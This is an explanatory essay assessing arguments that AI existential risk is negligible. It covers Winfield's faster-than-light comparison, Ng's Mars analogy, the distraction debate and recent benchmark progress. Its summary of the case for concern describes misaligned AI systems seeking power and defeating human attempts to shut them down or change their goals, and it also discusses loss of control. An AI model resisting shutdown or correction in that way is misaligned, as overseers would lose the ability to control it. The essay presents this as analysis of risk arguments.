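# Arguments that existential risk from AI is negligible, from Alan Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel to the present

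## What it means to call AI risk negligible

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. People who study AI disagree about it to an unusual degree. Risk researchers hold that the danger deserves serious work now, while sceptics hold that it is zero, tiny or too small to act on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments requested at a 2023 summit, found that experts disagreed about how likely AI systems were to undermine human control within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance and wanted attention paid to it because the harm could be so severe.

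The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). It covers risks that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes. In the others, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good order and ruins itself afterwards. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues prefer to restrict the term to extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate argue about. If people lived on forever under machines they could no longer direct or replace, Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe, but Swoboda and colleagues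 would not. The definition therefore affects whether the risk counts as negligible, since someone could sensibly think extinction very improbable and still worry about this outcome.

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they use the label loosely. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that two of the most alarmed risk researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, avoid the term because people disagree so much about its meaning. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings, as a chess program has the goal of winning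 because it defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins.

### The case that sceptics answer

The case for concern is roughly as follows. Companies build AI systems more capable than people, because the profits would be enormous and nothing in physics seems to forbid it. The goals of these systems differ from ours. One reason is that it is hard to specify everything we care about, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Another is that developers do not write a modern system's goals down line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and they cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave elsewhere. The systems then gain power, since money, computing hardware and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. When people notice the mistake and try to shut a system down or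 change its goals, they fail, because the system has prepared for the attempt and plans better than they do.

Swoboda and colleagues include one more element, an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability as AI improves AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews other versions of the argument. Ajeya Cotra focuses on training methods, arguing that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably ends in loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. Anthony Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A highly intelligent system that cannot act without a person's approval would not meet his criteria, so autonomy is a natural point for sceptics to challenge.

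The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines "loss of control" as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), most discussion concerns takeover by capable and misaligned systems. But the *International AI Safety Report* also describes a passive kind, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to oversee. Even a good argument that machines will never wish to dominate us does not address the passive kind.

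Misuse is a second route to catastrophe, and it requires neither misalignment nor superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use as its own category and puts loss of control under malfunctions. The main worry is weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. The essay *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a more general argument, that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and widen access to them. It also lists two replies, that a catastrophic technology may exist without anyone using it, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon even with advanced AI.

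In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) thinks that the possibility of deliberately malicious AI is the strongest argument against the sceptics, since nothing seems able to stop someone from designing a dangerous system on purpose. The argument works well against anyone who says AI cannot be dangerous, but it is weaker against someone who says extinction is improbable, because a malicious designer could try to cause it and fail.

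### The debate and who has written it down

Doubt about existential risk from AI is older than the public alarm. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and was sceptical of both that and any large-scale loss of control. The alarm reached a wide audience in 2014, when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave warnings of their own. The roboticist Alan Winfield replied that year by comparing the worry with worry about faster-than-light travel. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Academics, politicians and heads of leading AI companies signed it, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that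 a speech to the European Parliament echoed its wording. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states their thesis, where "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Kraus, reviewing the book, thought it left three things open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what would happen before anyone built one. He also thought it far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

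Swoboda and colleagues found that sceptics had made their case widely in opinion pieces, interviews and blog posts but had rarely developed it systematically in academic publications. They cite a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one exception. They therefore reconstructed three arguments themselves: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms; that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, which we have reason to deal with anyway; and that people will get several chances to stop before disaster. They judged that none of the three gives a compelling reason to set existential risk aside. However, they did not try to capture any particular critic's view, and an actual critic might have a better version of these arguments. One of the team also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development.

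*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) covers a wider range of objections, collected from interviews, magazine articles, blogs and papers. It groups them by claim, for example that the danger is far off, that we understand intelligence too poorly to worry, that other problems come first, that some necessary step is impossible, or that people will stay in control. The survey followed Yampolskiy's own list of about thirty-five objections in six groups. Both are valuable as catalogues but hard to trust as assessments, because Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes that the objections are wrong. Yampolskiy had earlier likened some sceptics to people who deny climate change because they reject the consensus of the AI safety community. People tend to join that community because they already take the danger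 seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence that the danger exists. The experts whose views the 2025 safety report summarised did not agree with one another.

### Four claims under one word

"The risk is negligible" can mean that the catastrophe is impossible, that it is possible but very improbable, that it is too distant to matter now, or that the risk is real but not worth the attention it takes. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who distinguishes objectors who deny that there is a problem from those who admit it but say we should not try to solve it. This division is useful but too coarse for judging evidence.

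Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, claimed that doomsday scenarios are impossible. He called them "logically incoherent at such a fundamental level" that we can dismiss them, because the AI in them would have to be so unstable that it could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. His argument, if correct, holds however fast AI improves, but a single coherent description of a dangerous system would refute it, even if nobody ever builds one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe such a system, which competently pursues the wrong goal and can be perfectly stable. Loosemore himself ends the same sentence by calling the scenarios "extremely implausible", which is a weaker claim than incoherence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy observe that others who say superintelligence can never exist also weaken their claim when pressed for a probability. Most give a very small one, usually above zero.

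Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She does not deny that there is a coherent story of how this could happen, so telling one does not refute her. Evidence about real systems does bear on her claim, such as how often they end up with the wrong goals and how reliably people catch the error. Acting on the claim also requires a number, or at least a range, because one chance in fifty and one in a million are both "very unlikely", and few people would treat them alike. "Speculative" is a separate complaint about how little anyone knows. Bostrom rightly objects that a risk can be difficult to quantify without being negligible, although the difficulty does not show that the risk is large either.

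A risk may also be called negligible because it is distant. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, by an anonymous AI researcher, calls the risk "absolutely real, but also far enough into the future" that we should carry on with both AI and safety research, and finds it "rather silly" to say that powerful AI could never be an existential threat. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long dangerous systems will take to arrive and how long the precautions will take. If the systems are forty years away and the precautions take fifty, we are already late, a point Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy press. The best answer they record is from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who doubted in 2015 that early work could achieve much and compared it to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Whether he was right depends on how closely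 today's systems resemble the dangerous ones, and his answer may be out of date because it predates large language models.

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be made without estimating the danger. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Testing the complaint requires evidence from newspapers, budgets and parliaments on whether such talk draws effort away from biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that it does. In September 2024 the governor of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose. They allow that there may be some trade-off. Their evidence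 is mostly American and doesn't show how much more attention present harms would otherwise have had, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say the distraction is large.

People often make several of these claims at once. Mitchell also said that the focus on existential threats takes attention from things that matter now, and her case depends on both claims. The lost attention would seem justified if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten, and the low probability would hardly be a reason to stop focusing on existential threats if doing so took no attention from anything else.

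### Conditional probability

Arguments about improbability usually involve several events that depend on one another, so they need the notion of conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose a commuter keeps a record for 100 mornings. It rains on 20 of them, and on 10 of those 20 her bus is late. On the 80 dry mornings it is late 4 times. Overall, then, the bus is late 14 times in 100, but given rain the probability is one half. To get the probability of a morning that is both wet and late, we multiply like this, where the upright bar means "given":

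P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late | rain) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Using the overall figure for lateness would give 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, less than a third of the right answer. The direction of the conditional probability also matters. Given that the bus is late, the probability of rain is 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent.

The case for concern has the same structure. Most people would put the probability that humans will fail to correct an AI system higher if they assumed that the system was far more capable than humans and pursued goals humans never intended.

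Bostrom argues that a sceptic's low estimate of risk should allow for the chance that the analysis behind it contains a crucial flaw, since the catastrophe might then be fairly likely. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a million. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in ten, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the original estimate, so nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the analysis was wrong. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure. If there were no reason to expect the catastrophe, its chance given a flawed analysis would also be minute, and allowing for error would barely change the total.

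## Alan Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel

The best-known statement that human-level AI is too remote to worry about comes from Alan Winfield, a British engineer who co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and is now emeritus professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England. He researched swarms of small robots and robots that carry a model of themselves. He also helped write a British standard for the ethical design of robots, chaired the group that wrote an international standard on transparency, and proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. So he does think machines can do harm, and his doubts in 2014 were specifically about the risk from human-level AI.

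In February 2014 an *Observer* interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then Google's newest director of engineering, led to headlines about robots outsmarting their makers in 2029. Winfield responded on his blog with *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), in which he called Kurzweil "profoundly wrong". He argued that intelligence is several abilities, social and emotional as well as logical. It also depends on having a body, so engineers would have to design body and mind together, and they had no suitable method for doing so. An adult's intelligence takes years of development and nurture, which roboticists had only begun to study. Faster computers would not be enough, just as a heap of marble is not enough for a cathedral, because the builders also need a design and the know-how to carry it out. Nobody knew how to make a machine that could apply what it learned in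 one setting to a completely different problem.

Winfield concluded that engineers would need "whole new theories", including theories of intelligence and development. He added that no very large project was tackling these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, had reached the shortlist for a ten-year European programme but did not get funding.

Winfield first made the comparison in a *Guardian* article that August, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster* (2014); the February post doesn't mention space travel. He claimed that the gulf between present computing and human-level AI was as wide as the gulf between present space flight and practical faster-than-light flight, and people have repeated the comparison ever since. His position was milder than the headline suggests. Robohub (2014), a news site for roboticists, summarised it as "We need to be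 cautious, but can maintain control". He also set out five conditions in the article that would all have to hold before AI became an existential problem.

On 3 September 2014, Robohub ran a passage by Alan Winfield from the *Guardian* under the title *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion and the loss of control that might follow. Winfield asks us to consider the possibility that somebody invents faster-than-light travel within the next hundred years, then imagines describing all the nightmares that its misuse might cause. He predicts that by the end we will have forgotten climate change and will want all research on faster-than-light travel stopped at once, a comic demand because hardly any such research exists.

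Winfield makes three claims with the comparison and the thought experiment, and each could be false while the others were true. He claims that human-level AI is very remote. He claims that worrying about it commits the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis, which means giving one possibility serious attention before any evidence has singled it out from the others. And he claims that the worry distracts us from real risks, and he names man-made climate change and bioterrorism. If human-level AI turned out to be ten years away, it could still be true that nobody in 2014 had good evidence for it. The worry might also be well founded and still draw effort away from climate change.

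### What human brains prove

The thought experiment relies on a technology that we have reason to think will never exist. According to special relativity, the energy needed to bring an object of mass m to a speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 99 per cent of the speed of light γ is about 7, and bringing a single kilogram to that speed takes roughly as much energy as Britain uses in electricity in six months. As v gets closer to c, γ grows without limit, so no finite amount of energy is enough to reach light speed, let alone pass it. A faster-than-light signal would also arrive before it left, as some observers would see it. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a possible way round this, in which a bubble of warped space carries the ship along, but the bubble requires matter with negative energy density, and nobody knows how to make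 anything like enough of that.

No known law of physics prevents human-level AI in this way. A human brain achieves that level of intelligence with ordinary matter and about twenty watts of power. An article from the University of Otago makes this point, but adds that while we know human-level intelligence is possible, for superintelligence "we do not even know that", since there may be an undiscovered upper limit to intelligence. The brain therefore supports the first step in the case for concern, that human-level AI is possible, but the later steps need their own arguments.

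Even for the first step, the existence of brains proves only that intelligence is possible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose accepted that brains are intelligent but denied that digital computers ever could be. When nature shows that something can be done, engineers may do it soon afterwards or not for a very long time. Physicists had watched radium give off energy for years by 1914, when H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft drop atomic bombs, and real ones fell 31 years later. Nuclear fusion powers the Sun, and researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no commercial power station runs on it yet. In 2014 nobody could have told from the existence of brains alone which of these cases AI would resemble.

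This reply doesn't refute Winfield's claim that the gulf is enormous, because he never said human-level AI was impossible. In the February post he even imagined that some inventor had already built a robot with the potential for it, and doubted only that the robot would have time to grow up by 2029.

It does damage the thought experiment, though. We find the starship worry absurd partly because starships are far off and partly because we think they will never exist, and only the first reason could apply to AI. To see how much of the absurdity comes from distance alone, we can replace the starship with something remote that physics does allow. Suppose Winfield had asked his readers to consider that somebody might find a cheap way to make a nuclear weapon at home in the next hundred years. The nightmares would be easy to describe. Few people would conclude that the world should drop everything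 else, but most wouldn't laugh if a university paid a dozen people to think about it. Risk researchers in 2014 were asking for something much closer to that small research group.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a stronger claim than Winfield's. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay in *Aeon*, he granted that true AI is not logically impossible but called it "utterly implausible". He argued that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about how our own brains work. He agreed that we would be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, but wrote that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Winfield's claim is that such AI is very distant, which leaves open that people might one day build it, while Floridi's gives no reason to expect that they ever will.

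The weak point in Floridi's argument is its assumption that we cannot build intelligence without understanding it. People bred dogs long before anyone knew about genes, and engineers ran steam engines for a century before physicists had a science of heat. Modern AI has developed similarly, since its makers often cannot explain why a system performs well. Floridi might answer that performing well is not the same as being intelligent. He may be right, but a system that performed well enough at planning, persuasion and research could be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

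### Privileging the hypothesis

Winfield was criticizing risk researchers with a term that one of them had coined. Yudkowsky introduced the name of the fallacy in *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. He describes a murder in a town of a million people, with no witnesses and no fingerprints. A detective admits that nothing points to anyone in particular, then proposes investigating Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it.

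If each good clue rules out half of the remaining suspects, getting from a million suspects to a shortlist of ten takes about 17 clues, since 17 halvings reduce the number by a factor of about 131,000. Getting from ten suspects to one takes only three or four more. Most of the detective work is therefore in narrowing the suspects to a shortlist, and the detective has skipped that part. Snodgrass may be guilty, but the police had no reason to single him out, and after they spend a week asking where he was that night, he will seem much more suspicious than anyone else in town.

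Winfield thinks that vivid stories about superintelligence work in the same way, and some of them surely do. Whether the criticism is fair in general depends on what evidence could put a future technology on the shortlist. Useful evidence would show that the technology is possible, that capable, well-funded people are making progress towards building it, and that there is some reason to expect harm if they succeed. Faster-than-light travel fails on the first two counts, and there is little point in discussing its harms if nobody can build it.

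In 2014 AI was a stronger prospect than faster-than-light travel. Anyone who thought that a computer could in principle do what a brain does could take brains as proof that general AI was possible. People were also trying to build it. Six days before his post about 2029, Winfield had written on the same blog about Google's purchase of DeepMind, a British company. He attributed the excitement to Google's celebrity, since a large AI company had merely bought a small one. But DeepMind's founders had set out to build general intelligence, and Google had paid a reported £400 million for the company, when nobody was spending such sums on starship designs.

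Researchers had also made progress. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising the objects in photographs. For 15.3 per cent of the pictures, none of the network's five best guesses was right, compared with 26.3 per cent for the runner-up. The result showed that the method worked on one hard problem, which was some evidence that it would work on others, though in 2014 nobody could say how many. A sceptic could fairly point out that recognising photographs is a long way from general intelligence, and that since the 1960s researchers had been promising human-level AI within a generation.

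The weakest part of the argument for existential risk was the reason to expect harm. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in summer 2014, shortly before Winfield's first *Guardian* article, consists mostly of reasoning about systems that did not exist. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) thought the book made a good case for giving the subject careful thought. But in 2014 there was very little evidence of real machines misbehaving. Some sceptics went on thinking there was none. In 2023 the roboticist Noel Sharkey told the Science Media Centre, which collects comments from scientists for journalists, that there was no existential threat from AI "or any evidence for one".

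The answer therefore depends on which hypothesis we mean. By 2014 there was enough evidence to make "somebody may build human-level AI this century" worth studying, but not enough to call it likely. There was much less evidence for any particular story in which the AI escapes, copies itself and kills everyone. A person who spent years on the details of one such story would have resembled the detective. Risk researchers based most of their case on the general hypothesis and used the stories as illustrations. Winfield was writing in a newspaper, and newspapers mostly printed the stories.

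The murder also differs from AI in a way that matters for Winfield's point about the climate. If Snodgrass is guilty, everyone else in town is innocent, so any reason to suspect him is a reason to suspect the others less. But AI and climate change can both be dangerous, so evidence that AI is dangerous is not evidence that the climate is safe. If the two worries compete, they compete only for people's time and money.

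### How wide the gulf is now

Another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, gave a timescale in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in November 2014. He told readers to relax, because those who feared malevolent AI misunderstood how far we were from machines with intentions of any kind. He thought it a mistake to worry about such machines in the next few hundred years. Winfield gave no date for human-level AI, except to deny that it would come by 2029, which has not yet passed. But we can ask whether AI has progressed since he wrote, and whether it has done so on the problems he thought were hardest.

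One measure, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time skilled people need, and most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the figure at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction to METR's method lowered recent values by up to a fifth. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that point. The tasks are tidy, with success that is easy to check, and most employers would not leave a worker who fails half the time unsupervised for two days, but in three years models have gone from tasks of a few minutes to some that take two working days.

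AI improved faster at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the level saturated. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and revised the set, but these corrections cannot plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

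ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark closest to Winfield's complaint that machines could not learn something and then apply it to completely different problems. It puts players into small games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The lower figure is fairer for comparing models. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

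Winfield was right in February 2014 that computing power is not enough without a design. But one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, underlies most of today's leading language models, and much of the progress since has come from giving these models more computing power and data. Computing power has mattered more than he expected. The new theory of intelligence that he thought engineers would need has not arrived, but they achieved these results without it. Either these abilities did not require such a theory, or they are not yet the kind of intelligence he had in mind.

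Some prominent researchers take the second view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), in the French magazine *Alliancy*. If he is right, high scores may be a poor measure of the distance that remains. Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating early success as a sign that the goal is near, and he liked his brother's example of a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it has made progress towards the Moon. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, also disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*.

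The objection is serious because a test measures only what its designers thought to include, and AI researchers have often found that a machine could pass a test without having the broader ability it was meant to reveal. But the objection can survive any test result. Someone who holds that language models are a dead end ought to say which tasks they will still fail at in two years. Otherwise, the models could keep improving without anyone learning how far the method can go. LeCun objects to one method but does not think human-level AI is impossible, and other methods may take less time than he expects, or more.

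Winfield's argument holds up best for robots, the subject of his prediction. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts fairly easily, but that the perception and movement of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. Robots have improved since then. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described a robotic arm that takes a spoken request, looks round an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee, adjusting when something gets in its way. But human adults find this easy. If "as smart as a human" includes being able to cook, climb a ladder and look after a toddler, no machine is close, and Winfield's prediction for 2029 looks safe.

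How reassuring this is depends on which abilities a catastrophe would require. A system that could plan, write software and persuade people might do a great deal of damage without a robot body, because it could get people to do physical work by paying or deceiving them. It would still depend on those people, and on power stations and factories run by people, so the clumsiness of robots may well delay some kinds of catastrophe. But that clumsiness does not show that the gap between current AI and AI capable of causing a catastrophe is as wide as the one Winfield described.

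On the spaceflight side of the comparison, the fastest spacecraft flown by 2014 was Helios 2, which had reached about 70 kilometres a second in 1976. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 192 kilometres a second in December 2024, or 0.064 per cent of the speed of light, with the help of the Sun's gravity. Nobody has made any progress towards travelling faster than light. Whatever we think of the benchmarks, the two gulfs no longer look equally wide, and it is doubtful that they ever were. Winfield has continued to work on standards for robots and AI, but he does not seem to have publicly withdrawn or renewed the comparison in 2023 or later.

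### Whether the worry crowds out other risks

The claim that worry about existential risk crowds out attention to other problems does not depend on how near human-level AI is, and it became more popular as AI improved. Matthew Warren, who directs a cyber security centre in Melbourne, repeated it almost exactly in RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*. He called the 2023 statement on extinction "all hype that takes away from real challenges", such as global warming and famine. In an AIhub discussion of the same statement, Sabine Hauert of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory said that many people in the field thought existential threats were perhaps far away, and a distraction.

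Other critics worry that attention is drawn away from other problems with AI, whereas Winfield and Warren worry about the climate or another danger from outside AI. The design researchers Pilling and Coulton think that talk of the singularity distracts from the biases that machine learning introduces. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it. Most of the evidence concerns distraction from other AI problems, not the distraction that Winfield describes.

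The best test of the critics' version is *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. The participants then said how much various dangers from AI concerned them.

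The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe. Their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs was much higher to begin with and did not change. If the distraction argument were right, that concern should have fallen. The result fits the signs that Swoboda and colleagues had found in Californian legislation and in trends of public interest.

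But the experiments measured how people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. A person can easily worry about two things at once and tick "very concerned" for both, but an hour of a parliamentary committee's time or a newspaper's front page can usually go to only one subject. If talk of extinction does crowd out other problems, we should expect it to happen in parliaments and newspapers, where a survey of the public would miss it. Lazar and colleagues noted in May 2023 that Downing Street had invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it, so people in government had begun to spend some time on it.

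The most useful evidence for Winfield's version comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when a new danger suddenly dominated the news. Psychologists have long suspected that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. In *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), Matthew Sisco and colleagues compared people's worry about COVID-19 and climate change, and the attention each received. They found no sign that worry about one reduced worry about the other, but attention to climate change did fall as attention to the virus rose. Winfield's phrase about taking our eyes off other risks is a claim about attention, so this evidence suggests that he was describing something that can happen.

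It is less clear whether the AI debate has drawn attention away from other risks. It is unlikely to push climate change out of the news as much as COVID-19 did, because the pandemic closed schools and filled hospitals. Nobody appears to have measured whether it has done so at all. Bioterrorism, Winfield's other example, has if anything received more attention because of the debate, since the fear that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon is now one of the main reasons people give for worrying about AI. A government that acted on that fear by checking orders for synthetic DNA, or by watching for new diseases, would be working on a risk that Winfield thought we were about to forget.

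## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

About six months after Winfield's article, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which, unlike faster-than-light travel, is physically possible. Ng had taught at Stanford and helped start Google Brain, an early deep-learning project, and was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, which appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and people might be dying there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He worried more about machines' effect on jobs.

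Ng was saying that work on dangerous AI was premature, not that dangerous AI was implausible, since people may well settle Mars one day. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that when he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to committees studying the problem, as long as he did not have to join one. LessWrong readers disagreed about his meaning in the discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (2015; "UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One thought Ng had admitted that he did not know how to do useful work on the problem, which might be true even of someone who took it seriously. Another replied that by comparing it to a problem nobody could sensibly work on, Ng had made the worry look ridiculous.

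His conclusion follows if dangerous AI is a long way off, if people will get enough warning as it approaches, and if nothing they do before then would help much. Ng said it was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and that he could not see how to work productively on something so remote. The assumption about warning is clearer in a later version of the remark, which Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) quoted in *AI's Promise and Risks*: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

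Overpopulation on Mars fits these assumptions well. Suppose 1,000 people settle there and their number doubles every 25 years. Reaching a billion would take about 20 doublings, or 500 years, and the settlers could track their numbers throughout. But other problems on Mars have to be prevented in advance. Bacteria from Earth could ruin the search for Martian life, and nobody could remove them afterwards. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore required states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and NASA baked its two Viking landers to sterilise them before their launch in 1975. Engineers took this precaution long before anyone could travel to Mars because the first mistake might have been permanent. Risk researchers think a mistake with AI could also be permanent.

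Stuart Russell objects to the comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put enormous resources into making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI development to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what we would breathe, drink or eat when we arrived. This corrects a real fault in Ng's version, but it assumes that advanced AI would be deadly without special precautions. Ng would dispute that, whereas everyone knows that people die without air. Russell's version therefore shows that the worry is not absurd but leaves the size of the danger open.

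### Rutherford, Szilard and overdue inventions

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell also warns against confidence that a technology is far away, using nuclear energy as his example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, thought of a nuclear chain reaction almost at once. If a neutron struck a nucleus and released two more neutrons, those two could release four, and so on. Twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

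Rutherford was reasoning from the methods he knew. Firing particles at nuclei used far more energy than it released, and he saw no way around that. Ng reasoned similarly in 2015 when he saw no path from the software he worked on to anything dangerous. He told Fortune (2015) that deep learning was a very narrow form of learning, which mostly mapped an input to an output. Large language models start from the same kind of mapping, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the output. This form of learning has turned out to be much less narrow than he thought, although developers now add other kinds of training. Ng's claim that people learn from far less data than machines do was better supported.

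But this is one story, and people retell it because Rutherford was wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible* opens, half in jest, with Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. To know how often inventions surprise experts, we would also have to count the elderly scientists who were right and the inventions that experts expected too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Wernher von Braun's 1969 plan had astronauts landing on Mars in 1982. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and no vaccine is available yet.

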